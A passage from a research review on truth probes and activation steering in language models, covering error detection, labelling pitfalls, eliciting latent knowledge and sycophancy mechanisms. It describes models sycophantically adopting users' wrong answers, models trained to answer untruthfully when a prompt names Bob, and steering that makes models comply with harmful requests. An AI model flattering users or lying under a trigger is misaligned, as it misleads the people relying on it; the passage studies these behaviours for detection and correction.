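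A random vector causing the same disturbance raised abstentions on uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the learned direction contributed something. Stronger random vectors also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones, so uncertain answers seem easy to change by steering in any direction.

Steering rarely corrected wrong answers. The three models had 71, 33 and 35 cases where the first answer was wrong but at least one of the other five was right. Steering with the learned direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random vector. In total, that is about 10 corrections out of 139 for the learned direction and about 9 for the random one. Sadeghi and Becker think both vectors only changed answers that were nearly tied.

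These groups are small, and five samples can all miss a right answer that the model sometimes gives. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance that all five miss it is (1 − p)⁵, which is 44% when p is 0.15. So for some of the errors classed as uncertain, the model could have given the right answer with more samples.

A probe on the hidden states was also no better at separating uncertain from confident errors than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The probe was more useful for deciding when to steer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the model only on the questions it flagged, abstentions on uncertain errors rose by 29, 25 and 17 points. Steering on every question, at a strength that lost as many correct answers, raised them by 25, 12 and 15 points.

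### Confident errors that a probe can detect

Probes have done better on some other confident errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three models excerpts from company filings and asked them to calculate figures such as a percentage change. The main test used about 6,100 questions from the FinQA benchmark. Wang called an answer confident if the model reached the same figure in eight further attempts. The best output signal in the table is either the probability of the answer's tokens or the model's own verdict when asked whether its answer is true.

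| Model | Confident answers that were wrong | AUROC, best output signal | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20% | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The probe's advantage was largest when the model had found the right figures but calculated wrongly, and when its answer had the wrong sign. For these errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.81, while a combination of the output signals reached at most 0.61. If reviewers could check only a fifth of Qwen's answers, they would catch 45% of all errors by ranking the answers with the probe, compared with 37% by using the model's own verdict.

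The probe's AUROC overstates how much the probe learned from the trained model. Wang also fitted a probe to a copy of Qwen with random weights, using fewer questions, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. A probe that read the trained models before they began to answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how likely a model is to get a question wrong, rather than whether a particular answer is wrong.

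The advantage was less certain on a second financial benchmark, which had only 44 to 74 confident errors per model. Applying a probe trained on one benchmark to the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals.

Errors could be easier to detect in Wang's task than in the tasks used by Cheang and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker. The filing contains the figures the model needs, so the model doesn't have to recall them. The model also writes out its calculation, and the probe averages over all the tokens it writes, where a misstep may leave traces. There is less to detect when the model recalls a false association in a single step.

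Other experiments with information in the prompt fit this explanation. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on prompts that contained the right value alongside competing ones. When the model chose wrongly, a probe could still identify the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect corrupted intermediate steps that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

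The disagreement about confident errors is smaller than it appears. Cheang and colleagues' best probe scored 0.69 on Llama's associated hallucinations, and Wang's scored 0.70 on the confident errors of a later Llama model. The tasks and error definitions differ, but in both cases the hidden states contained a modest amount of information about errors that the output probabilities mostly lacked. Wang used the probe only to flag answers and did not test whether steering along its direction corrects them.

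Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence that hidden states contain some general information about correctness in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answers and trained probes to detect whether the appended word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong word, so the probes could not succeed from the answer's length or style alone. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA.

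These were non-linear probes, which could still combine a shortcut with the appended word. For example, if long answers are usually wrong, a probe could learn to classify "False" as correct after long answers and "True" as correct after short ones. A linear probe cannot do this unless the model has already combined the shortcut and the word, so its results are better evidence. Also, only a linear probe gives a single direction for steering. The best-fitted linear probes scored 0.63 to 0.70 on the second set and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. Even these probes may have detected the model's confidence in its answer, since confidence also helps predict whether "True" is correct.

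### What labels do to the target

Wrong labels affect steering as well as detection. Steering toward the label that marks "humans have five senses" as true, for example, could turn a right answer into a wrong one. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that TruthfulQA, which supplied the labels for several of the steering experiments described above, contains some wrong or outdated answers.

Correct labels can also misrepresent what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label it false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has learned nothing about where the city is. Training a probe on such labels fits it to human judgments that may not correspond to anything in the model.

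The choice of wrong answers also affects what a probe learns. Researchers often pair a correct answer with an invented wrong one that the model would be unlikely to write. *Inside-Out* (2025) warns that the probe may then learn which answer the model is more likely to write. The paper instead trains its probe on questions the model can mostly answer correctly, but does not test whether this avoids the problem.

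Labels from another model add that model's mistakes. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions and found that they agreed on 95.3%. GPT-5 mini accepted only 4 answers that people had marked wrong, but rejected 83 that people had marked correct, typically because those answers were hedged or incomplete. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a model's labels were only 74.9% accurate on a benchmark that required checking answers against supplied text.

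Random errors do less damage to a direction than lopsided ones. If the two classes are the same size and a fraction ε of the labels in each is flipped at random, the expected mean difference becomes

(1 − 2ε) × (true mean difference)

With 15% of labels flipped, it is 70% as long but points the same way.

Now suppose a judge wrongly rejects some hedged answers. Let one number in the hidden state be 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and another be 1 for hedged answers and 0 for plain ones. Take 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, with 20 of each hedged. With accurate labels, the mean for answers labeled correct minus the mean for answers labeled wrong is (2, 0). If the judge marks 10 of the hedged correct answers as wrong, the difference becomes (1.82, −0.16). Steering along this vector makes the model hedge slightly less, including on questions where it should hedge. The effect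 is small here but would grow with the judge's bias.

Labellers' errors are harder to avoid when a model has information that people lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. The system might detect that someone had tampered with a camera, while a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The center's *ELK prize results* discuss the danger of training a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude instead of what the system has detected. A simulator fits correct labels as well as an honest report does. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but a language model's hidden states may already contain predictions of what people would say.

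Some evidence suggests that models can represent truth separately from human belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked at false statements that people in a past era believed. The direction separating them from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's direction. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), models gave untruthful answers when the prompt contained the name Bob, but not when it contained Alice. A probe trained to predict the truthful answers in Alice's prompts still predicted them in Bob's, where the model's output did not match them. The probe also worked on hard questions when trained only on easy ones, though slightly less well.

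These results are encouraging when the labels come from questions people can check. However, probes trained on Bob's labels also generalized to other prompts, so the same hidden states can be used to train a probe for the wrong answers.

### What steering could recover

Steering can correct an error only if the model can produce the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) tested whether models could do so by rewording questions and varying the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation.

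With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and the rest involved expressed uncertainty. More rewordings might uncover more right answers, so 36% is an upper limit. Kim and colleagues then tried existing methods for reducing hallucinations. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations, while those that only changed how the model generated its answer corrected almost none.

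Some models may have more room for improvement. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked a version of Claude to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists. In 61% of the questions it got wrong, the model answered correctly when asked directly about each of the two facts it needed. Steering might help a model use such facts, though the PopQA experiment gives little evidence that it does.

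If the model lacks a fact, a fixed vector cannot supply it, and the best outcome is for the model to express uncertainty. A simple instruction may often be enough to achieve this. When Kim and colleagues added a version of the prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed uncertainty in response to at least one version. The remaining errors were no easier to correct, and the uncertainty-based methods missed half of them.

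## Could the direction carry agreement with the user?

A truth probe may give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Steering toward it could then make a model more sycophantic, or more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view when it would otherwise have answered correctly. The rising score would look like a gain in truthfulness. A user's opinion changes what a model's later layers encode just before it answers. But by the middle layers, hidden states can distinguish agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false one, so researchers may be able to separate truth from agreement if their training data include cases where the two conflict.

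### How agreement gets into a probe

In most conversations users are right about the facts they state, so an answer that agrees with them is usually true. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to detect either truth or agreement and score about equally well.

Raters can make this worse. Developers train models on people's judgments of which answer is better. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and others that these judgments contain biases that teach models to agree with the user. If researchers used similar ratings as truth labels, some wrong answers that agree with the user would be labeled correct. This would shift the mean difference toward agreement, just as a judge who rejects hedged answers shifts it away from hedging.

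Balanced examples and accurate labels may not be enough, because where the probe reads the hidden state also matters. By the time the model is about to answer, the user's opinion may already have changed the answer it will give.

### How an opinion changes the answer

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and added a sentence in which the user says they believe a wrong option is correct. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

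These rates overstate sycophancy because they include questions the models could not have answered. A model that guesses among four options will match the user a quarter of the time. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used only science, medicine and engineering questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt included no user opinion. For 32.8% of these, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer.

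The user's claimed expertise made little difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In six of the seven models, rates of agreement with self-described beginners and experts differed by less than 4 percentage points. In the seventh, Pythia 6.9B, agreement was 7 points higher with experts. Changing an expert's opinion from "I believe" to "they believe" had a larger effect, lowering average agreement from 62% to 48%. Farquhar and colleagues attributed the opinion in their probing experiments to a third person, Alice, so those experiments may understate how strongly a user's own opinion can affect a probe.

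To find where the change happens, Wang and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer directly into a preference among the four options. In Llama, the preferences with and without an opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when an opinion was present. This technique only detects an answer once it is in a form the model could output, so it would miss an earlier effect of the opinion.

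Chen and colleagues found such an effect by comparing three versions of each question:

- The plain prompt gives the question and four options, and the model answers correctly, say with D.
- The opinion prompt adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model wrongly answers B.
- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of two options, so that B is now correct, and the model answers B.

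The letter changes from D to B in both altered prompts, but only the opinion prompt makes the model wrong. Chen and colleagues then used a method called patching:

1. Run the plain prompt and save the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
2. Run one of the altered prompts, and replace its hidden state at the same layer and token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the answer moves back toward D.

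They measured the model's preference for D over B on a logarithmic scale and calculated

recovery = (preference after patching − preference with altered prompt) / (preference with plain prompt − preference with altered prompt)

For example, if the preference is 4 with the plain prompt, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

In Llama, patching the label-swapped prompt had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 on, so the model evidently starts retrieving its answer there. Patching the opinion prompt began to have an effect around layer 12, so the opinion reached the last token several layers before the answer did.

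Chen and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time. Some heads before layer 17 affected the answer only when the prompt contained an opinion. From layer 17 on, largely the same heads affected the answer whether an opinion or a swap had changed the letter. Probes trained on each head's output showed that the early heads encoded the user's answer and little about the correct one. The later heads encoded the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when it contained one.

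A probe that relied on those later heads would track the answer the model is about to give. It would do well on ordinary questions the model can answer and fail when a user has misled the model. Steering along its direction might strengthen the answer the model was already going to give. However, the full hidden state contains more than these heads add to it, so the correct answer may still be represented elsewhere in it. Chen and colleagues did not train a probe on the full hidden state to check.

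### Removing the opinion signal

The early heads account for most of the sycophancy in these experiments. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the opinion always changed the answer, so the starting rate was 100%. Replacing the outputs of Llama's four most influential early heads with their outputs from the plain prompt reduced the rate to 13.5%. The effect was spread across more heads in two other models, where replacing ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% (Mistral-7B) and 23.0% (Gemma-2-9B).

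Setting a head's output to zero is cruder, because it also removes anything else the head does. But removing a single head in Llama raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 percentage points, and no single removal lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by more than 6. In the other two models, the largest gains were 16 and 18 points, and losses were at most about 5. For this kind of error, blocking the opinion may be safer than steering toward truth, since it leaves the model's retrieval of the answer mostly intact.

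The early heads respond to more than a letter in the prompt. Eight of Llama's ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, when the questions had no options, and when the user gave the opinion after the model had already answered correctly. Only four were the same when the user expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") without giving an opinion. Several of the heads specific to doubt encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. A probe or remedy tested only on stated opinions might therefore fail when a user only expresses doubt.

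Seven of the ten heads were also among the top ten in the base version of Llama, before the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. That training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads, while the heads that retrieve the answer barely changed. This is consistent with raters rewarding agreement, though the experiment does not isolate which part of the training caused the change.

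### A two-by-two test

To tell a truth direction from an agreement direction, researchers need examples of the model agreeing and disagreeing both with users who are right and with users who are wrong. Questions with two possible answers keep this simple, because a model that disagrees with a wrong user must be right.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the reply agrees with the user and −2 if it disagrees. Half of the training replies are true, and the user is right 90% of the time for both true and false replies. The true replies then have an average agreement of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and the false ones have an average of −1.6. The mean difference between true and false replies is therefore (2, 3.2). If the user were right only half the time, it would be (2, 0).

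| Case | Reply | Hidden state | Score along (2, 3.2) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, model agrees | True | (1, 2) | 8.4 | 2 |
| User right, model disagrees | False | (−1, −2) | −8.4 | −2 |
| User wrong, model agrees | False | (−1, 2) | 4.4 | −2 |
| User wrong, model disagrees | True | (1, −2) | −4.4 | 2 |

The first direction has an AUROC of 0.99 on new data with the same mix as the training data. But when the user is wrong, its AUROC is 0, because every sycophantic reply scores higher than every honest one. These cases are too rare to lower the overall figure much.

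With the four cases weighted equally, true replies score 4 points higher than false ones along the first direction, but replies that agree with the user score 12.8 points higher than replies that disagree. Along the second direction, the differences are 4 and 0, as they should be for a truth direction.

The same design can test steering. Steering toward truth should make the model agree more often with users who are right and less often with users who are wrong. Steering toward agreement would make it agree more often with both. The test must include both kinds of user, because a model that contradicts everyone would pass a test with only mistaken users.

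### Are sycophantic and genuine agreement separate?

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used a design of this kind in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, with arithmetic problems and simple facts. A user states a right or wrong answer, and the assistant agrees or disagrees. To rule out cases where the model agrees because it doesn't know the answer, they kept only questions where it clearly preferred the correct answer and gave it in at least 40 of 50 attempts. They then computed a mean difference for sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a false claim), another for genuine agreement (agreeing with a true one), and a third for excessive praise of the user.

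Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Classification results for Llama-3.3-70B show the same change. In the early layers, 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic replies were classified as genuine agreement and only 24 as disagreement. In the late layers, the number classified as genuine agreement fell to 749. A probe in the early layers could therefore detect whether the assistant agreed with the user, but could hardly detect whether it was right to agree.

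Steering also separated the two. Adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, but changed the other behaviours by at most about 1 point. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviours separately.

A simpler explanation fits the two kinds of agreement equally well. Suppose the model has one direction T for whether the reply is true and another, A, for whether it agrees with the user. If the four cases are equally common, the mean difference for sycophantic agreement is proportional to A − T, and the one for genuine agreement to A + T. When A and T are at right angles, the cosine similarity between these is

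(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

where |A| and |T| are the lengths of the two vectors. A similarity of 0.99 means that T is only 7% as long as A, and 0.07 means that it is 93% as long. The observed change could therefore come from a truth signal that is weak in the early layers and grows to nearly the strength of the agreement signal.

This explanation also predicts the selective steering. Adding A − T pushes the model toward agreeing and toward false replies. Both pushes favour agreement when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right. The experiments do not show whether the model has two kinds of agreement or one kind combined with a truth signal. Either way, the middle layers contain information about truth that a probe could separate from agreement, and the early layers contain very little.

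Steering had smaller effects on harder questions. On a version of TruthfulQA in which users suggest answers, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3% and left genuine agreement almost unchanged, so most of the agreement with misinformation remained. Some of it may have been ignorance rather than sycophancy, because Vennemeyer and colleagues had not removed questions the model couldn't answer.

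### Probes tested on part of the design

Bajwa and Poesio trained their sycophancy probes on three of the four combinations, leaving out replies that wrongly contradict the user. They proposed, but did not run, a test of whether the probes merely detect an echo of the user's answer. The test measures each probe's AUROC at separating sycophantic replies from genuine agreements. A probe that detects only the echo would score 0.5, because both kinds of reply repeat the user's answer.

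Their published figures still say something about the result. Of the replies labelled as not sycophantic, 29% were genuine agreements and 71% corrected the user. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs against these two groups, so a probe that detected only the echo would score

0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.86

The best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples about the same subjects as its training data. Even if it separated sycophantic replies from corrections perfectly, it must have scored at least 0.92 against genuine agreements, so it was detecting more than an echo. On arithmetic, which was not in the training data, the best score was 0.879. The score against genuine agreements could then have been as low as 0.58. (Both calculations assume that the test sets had the same mix of replies as the training data.)

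Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, removed the echo problem by making the assistant agree every time. They built pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user's claim, based on Wikidata, is true. The assistant gives the same reply in both, such as "Yes, that's right," and agreement with a false claim counts as sycophancy. The user presents each claim in ten ways, including a hesitant guess, an appeal to authority and an emotional plea.

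A model may agree with a false claim because it is deferring to the user or because it does not know better. To exclude ignorance, Wu and Wei kept a pair only if a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, accepted the true version and rejected the false one. They expected larger models to know these facts too. But only about 12% of the pairs passed, fewer than the 25% expected if the small model had answered at random, so many may have passed by luck. Some false claims are also easy to reject without knowing the fact, such as one that puts an Indian politician in the Nazi party.

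The probes improved steadily with model size. With a million labels, Wu and Wei's fitted curve gives an AUROC of about 0.85 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.98 for the largest (72 billion). Larger models also needed far fewer labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90, with the number falling from about 130,000 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 780 for the largest. The test claims were about different kinds of fact from the training claims, so the probes had not simply memorised which answers go with which questions.

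However, these probes may not detect sycophancy. Because the assistant always agrees, a probe could succeed by judging the user's claim and ignoring the reply. The results are better evidence about truth probes. They show that, at least in the larger models, a probe can distinguish true claims from false ones despite pressure from the user and an agreeing reply. The data include no replies that correct the user, so they cannot show how a probe would score one. A probe that reads only the claim would give an honest correction of a false claim the same low truth score as a sycophantic reply.

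The assistant's replies in all three datasets are scripted. The unsteered model in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments almost never gave a sycophantic answer, so their directions come from scripted text rather than from the model's own sycophantic replies. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model did change its answer, and the heads that retrieve the answer then encoded the wrong one. A probe could separate scripted sycophancy from honesty and still fail in that situation. Running the two-by-two test on replies the model wrote itself would check this. Chen and colleagues' questions could supply the sycophantic replies, but cases in which a model wrongly contradicts a correct user would probably be harder to collect.

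## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering usually changes more than the behaviour it targets. Similarly, the drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol but also raised their blood pressure and aldosterone. A probe score, like a cholesterol reading, does not measure these side effects, so a truth vector could raise the score and make some answers more truthful but still leave the model less useful or less safe. Most of the evidence on steering's side effects comes from vectors for refusal, bias or style, so it applies to truth vectors only indirectly.

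### Why steering has side effects

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model probably represents many more features than that. The directions for different behaviours therefore overlap, so steering along one also changes the score along any other that is not at right angles to it. Even when two directions are at right angles, steering along one may still change the other behaviour through its effects on later layers.

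Steering strongly can also move the hidden state outside the range the model normally produces. Training did not expose the later layers to such states, so they may process them badly regardless of what the vector represents.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness. Another model rated every output for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. A vector that worked on its own target also significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median size of these changes was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors, so they did not come from disrupting the model alone. However, human raters reproduced the rating model's ordering for only 4 of 15 main behaviours, so people might not notice many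 of the same changes.

About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more explanatory or terser. A truth vector that also lengthened answers might therefore cause many other changes.

The similarity between two vectors predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

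Ong and colleagues made better forecasts without steering the model at all. They trained a probe r for each behaviour at a later layer, and used ordinary text to fit a linear map W from hidden states at the steered layer to hidden states at the later one. The predicted effect of steering with vector v is then

r·(Wv)

This method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58% of them. The method was less useful for predicting the size of side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not predict how much the vector would affect refusal. So a developer can't conclude that a truth vector is safe just because it is at right angles to the refusal direction.

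### Side effects on safety

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The benchmark, first released as SteeringControl, has 17 datasets. The researchers steered the models to comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured secondary behaviours, including sycophancy, political views, moral judgment and reasoning. Two of the methods remove the mean-difference direction from the hidden state, one adds the mean difference, and two add a direction along which the examples vary most, so none uses a probe's weights.

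They summarise the side effects as

entanglement = √(average squared change in the other scores)

Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours, including sycophancy, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. Their highest entanglement was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. Steering toward compliance with harmful requests consistently made the models more sycophantic.

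These averages can hide a serious problem in one area. If steering changes one of 16 other scores by 20 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the entanglement is √(20²/16), or only 5 points. Squaring also counts improvements the same as declines, so high entanglement doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

The hallucination results are the most relevant to truth directions. Two methods raised Llama's score on questions drawn from Wikipedia by 50% over its baseline, but barely changed Gemma's or Qwen's. When steering reduced hallucination, side effects were usually small but hard to predict. For example, steering against answers that contradict the supplied text shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

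Siu and colleagues also divide each method's improvement on the target behaviour by its entanglement. For hallucination in Gemma, this ratio was negative for four of the five methods. Entanglement cannot be negative, so the target behaviour must have got worse in those four cases, although Siu and colleagues interpret negative ratios as side effects outweighing the benefit.

### General abilities and closely related behaviours

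A model can keep its general abilities while steering damages a behaviour close to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model still writes fluently and does as well on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that steering preserves behaviours closely related to the target.
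- Robust specificity means that it also preserves them under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife, while still refusing requests that really are harmful. One of their five methods used the weights of a linear probe whose training examples included harmful requests and refusals. The table gives this method's results before and after steering, with general ability measured by MMLU (the multiple-choice exam) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

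| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% to 94% | 55% to 55% | 45% to 47% | 97% to 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% to 94% | 62% to 60% | 19% to 15% | 88% to 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% to 97% | 49% to 44% | 31% to 38% | 95% to 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% to 74% | 29% to 28% | 0% to 0% | 92% to 96% |

Steering along the probe direction had the intended effect and caused no statistically significant change in general ability. But it made both Llama models significantly less safe on harmful requests, which a test of general ability alone would have missed. Across the five methods, steering also tended to make the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

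But with 500 questions per test, a simple comparison could easily miss a 5-percentage-point drop in general ability. One method that trains its vector directly on example answers did much worse in Qwen, lowering its MMLU score by 29 points and its GSM8K score by 17.

Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on text in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. This worked, and the models could still answer from their own knowledge when the prompt contained no such text. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) was less favourable, reporting that steering often degraded performance substantially and that many studies measured the damage poorly.

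### Improvements that are something else

A score can improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, studied steering against social stereotypes. In models that had not been fine-tuned, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the difference did not show in aggregate scores.

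For example, suppose a model completes sentences with a stereotyped ending 50% of the time, a non-stereotyped one 30% of the time and an irrelevant one 20% of the time. Steering cuts irrelevant endings to 4% and raises non-stereotyped ones to 46%. The stereotyped share of relevant endings falls from 63% to 52%, even though the model still writes stereotyped endings 50% of the time.

Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates hidden states in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. This is a hypothesis, but it is a reason to retest a steering vector after fine-tuning the model.

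*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with a mean-difference vector meant to reduce sycophancy. The vector reduced agreement with both users' mistaken views and correct statements. The two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the model's hidden states, but the vector overlapped equally with both. Vennemeyer and colleagues' more selective vector suggests that this overlap is avoidable, but a test with only mistaken users would not have shown the difference between the two vectors.

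A steered model can appear more truthful only because it hedges or refuses more often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 of them correctly. Steering then makes it decline 20 questions it had answered correctly and 30 it had answered wrongly, while its other answers stay the same.

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that state nothing false | 50% | 80% |
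| Correct answers among questions attempted | 50% | 60% |
| Correct answers among all questions | 50% | 30% |

The model looks much more truthful on the first measure, although it has not corrected any errors. The change might still be worthwhile in medicine or law, where a wrong answer can be worse than none. In other uses, the loss of 20 correct answers could outweigh the benefit. Li and colleagues' combined TruthfulQA score would not improve with such a change, because it also counts informativeness.

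Multiple-choice tests have the opposite limitation. They force the model to choose an answer, so they cannot show whether it would hedge or refuse when writing freely. The PopQA experiment avoided this by letting the model abstain.

### Dose and response

Increasing the steering strength often helps at first, then damages the output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate these effects by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, one with the target property and one without it. Let P₊ and P₋ be those probabilities. They define

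preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give. Utility measures how likely the model is to give either answer at all, so it falls if the model becomes more likely to write nonsense or change the subject. The following example uses invented numbers for a true answer and a false one.

| Steering | True answer | False answer | Preference | Utility |
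|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Moderate | 24% | 12% | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Strong | 4% | 1% | 1.4 | −2.9 |

Strong steering gives the best preference but makes the true answer less likely than it was without steering. Sadeghi and Becker used preference, the gap between the log-probabilities of a true and a false answer, to measure truthfulness. Their fixed budget for disturbance guards against this problem because a direction can't score better in the comparison just by being pushed harder.

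In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues found that preference rose roughly linearly at low steering strengths, then flattened. Utility was usually highest near a strength of zero and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They explain the fall by assuming that normal hidden states lie near a curved surface and that later layers process them less reliably as steering moves them away from it. Curves based on this assumption fitted the data well, but other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

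The useful range of steering strengths depends partly on the quality of the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that ten examples were enough to find a direction, but vectors computed from 100 or more allowed stronger steering before the output became incoherent. Averaging more examples probably helps by removing noise. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the intended direction still has a perpendicular component 44% as long as the vector itself. That component grows with steering strength and may disturb the model without adding to the intended effect.

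A behaviour score means little once the output has broken down. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, found that some settings damaged Qwen so badly at the highest strengths that researchers could not tell a change in sycophancy from general collapse. The study avoided this range by choosing the strength on separate questions. In Bajwa and Poesio's arithmetic test, incoherent replies received the lowest possible rating for sycophancy, so a model can appear less sycophantic when its output has collapsed.

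### Differences between examples and models

Steering can improve the average result while making many individual answers worse. A 4-point fall in errors, like the one Cho and colleagues found in Qwen2-7B, could mean that steering corrected 4% of the answers and made none wrong, or corrected 14% and made 10% wrong. A developer would want to know which, especially if the new errors concerned one subject or one group of users.

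In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) counted the examples that steering moved away from the target answer. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with mean-difference vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards. Steering increased the average preference for the target answer but decreased it in about a third of the examples, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour might also move about half the examples each way, so the datasets near 50% were effectively unsteerable.

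A shift in the wrong direction does not necessarily change the model's answer, and Braun's count includes very small shifts. The experiments also used only one old model and did not include free writing. They still give developers a reason to inspect individual results as well as the average.

Braun found that steering was less reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in many directions, and when the two classes overlapped along the steering vector. The second finding gives more support for using detection to predict steering than the comparisons between layers and models do, since in those a high AUROC was a weak predictor of steering. But Braun measured separation along the vector used to steer, not along a separate probe.

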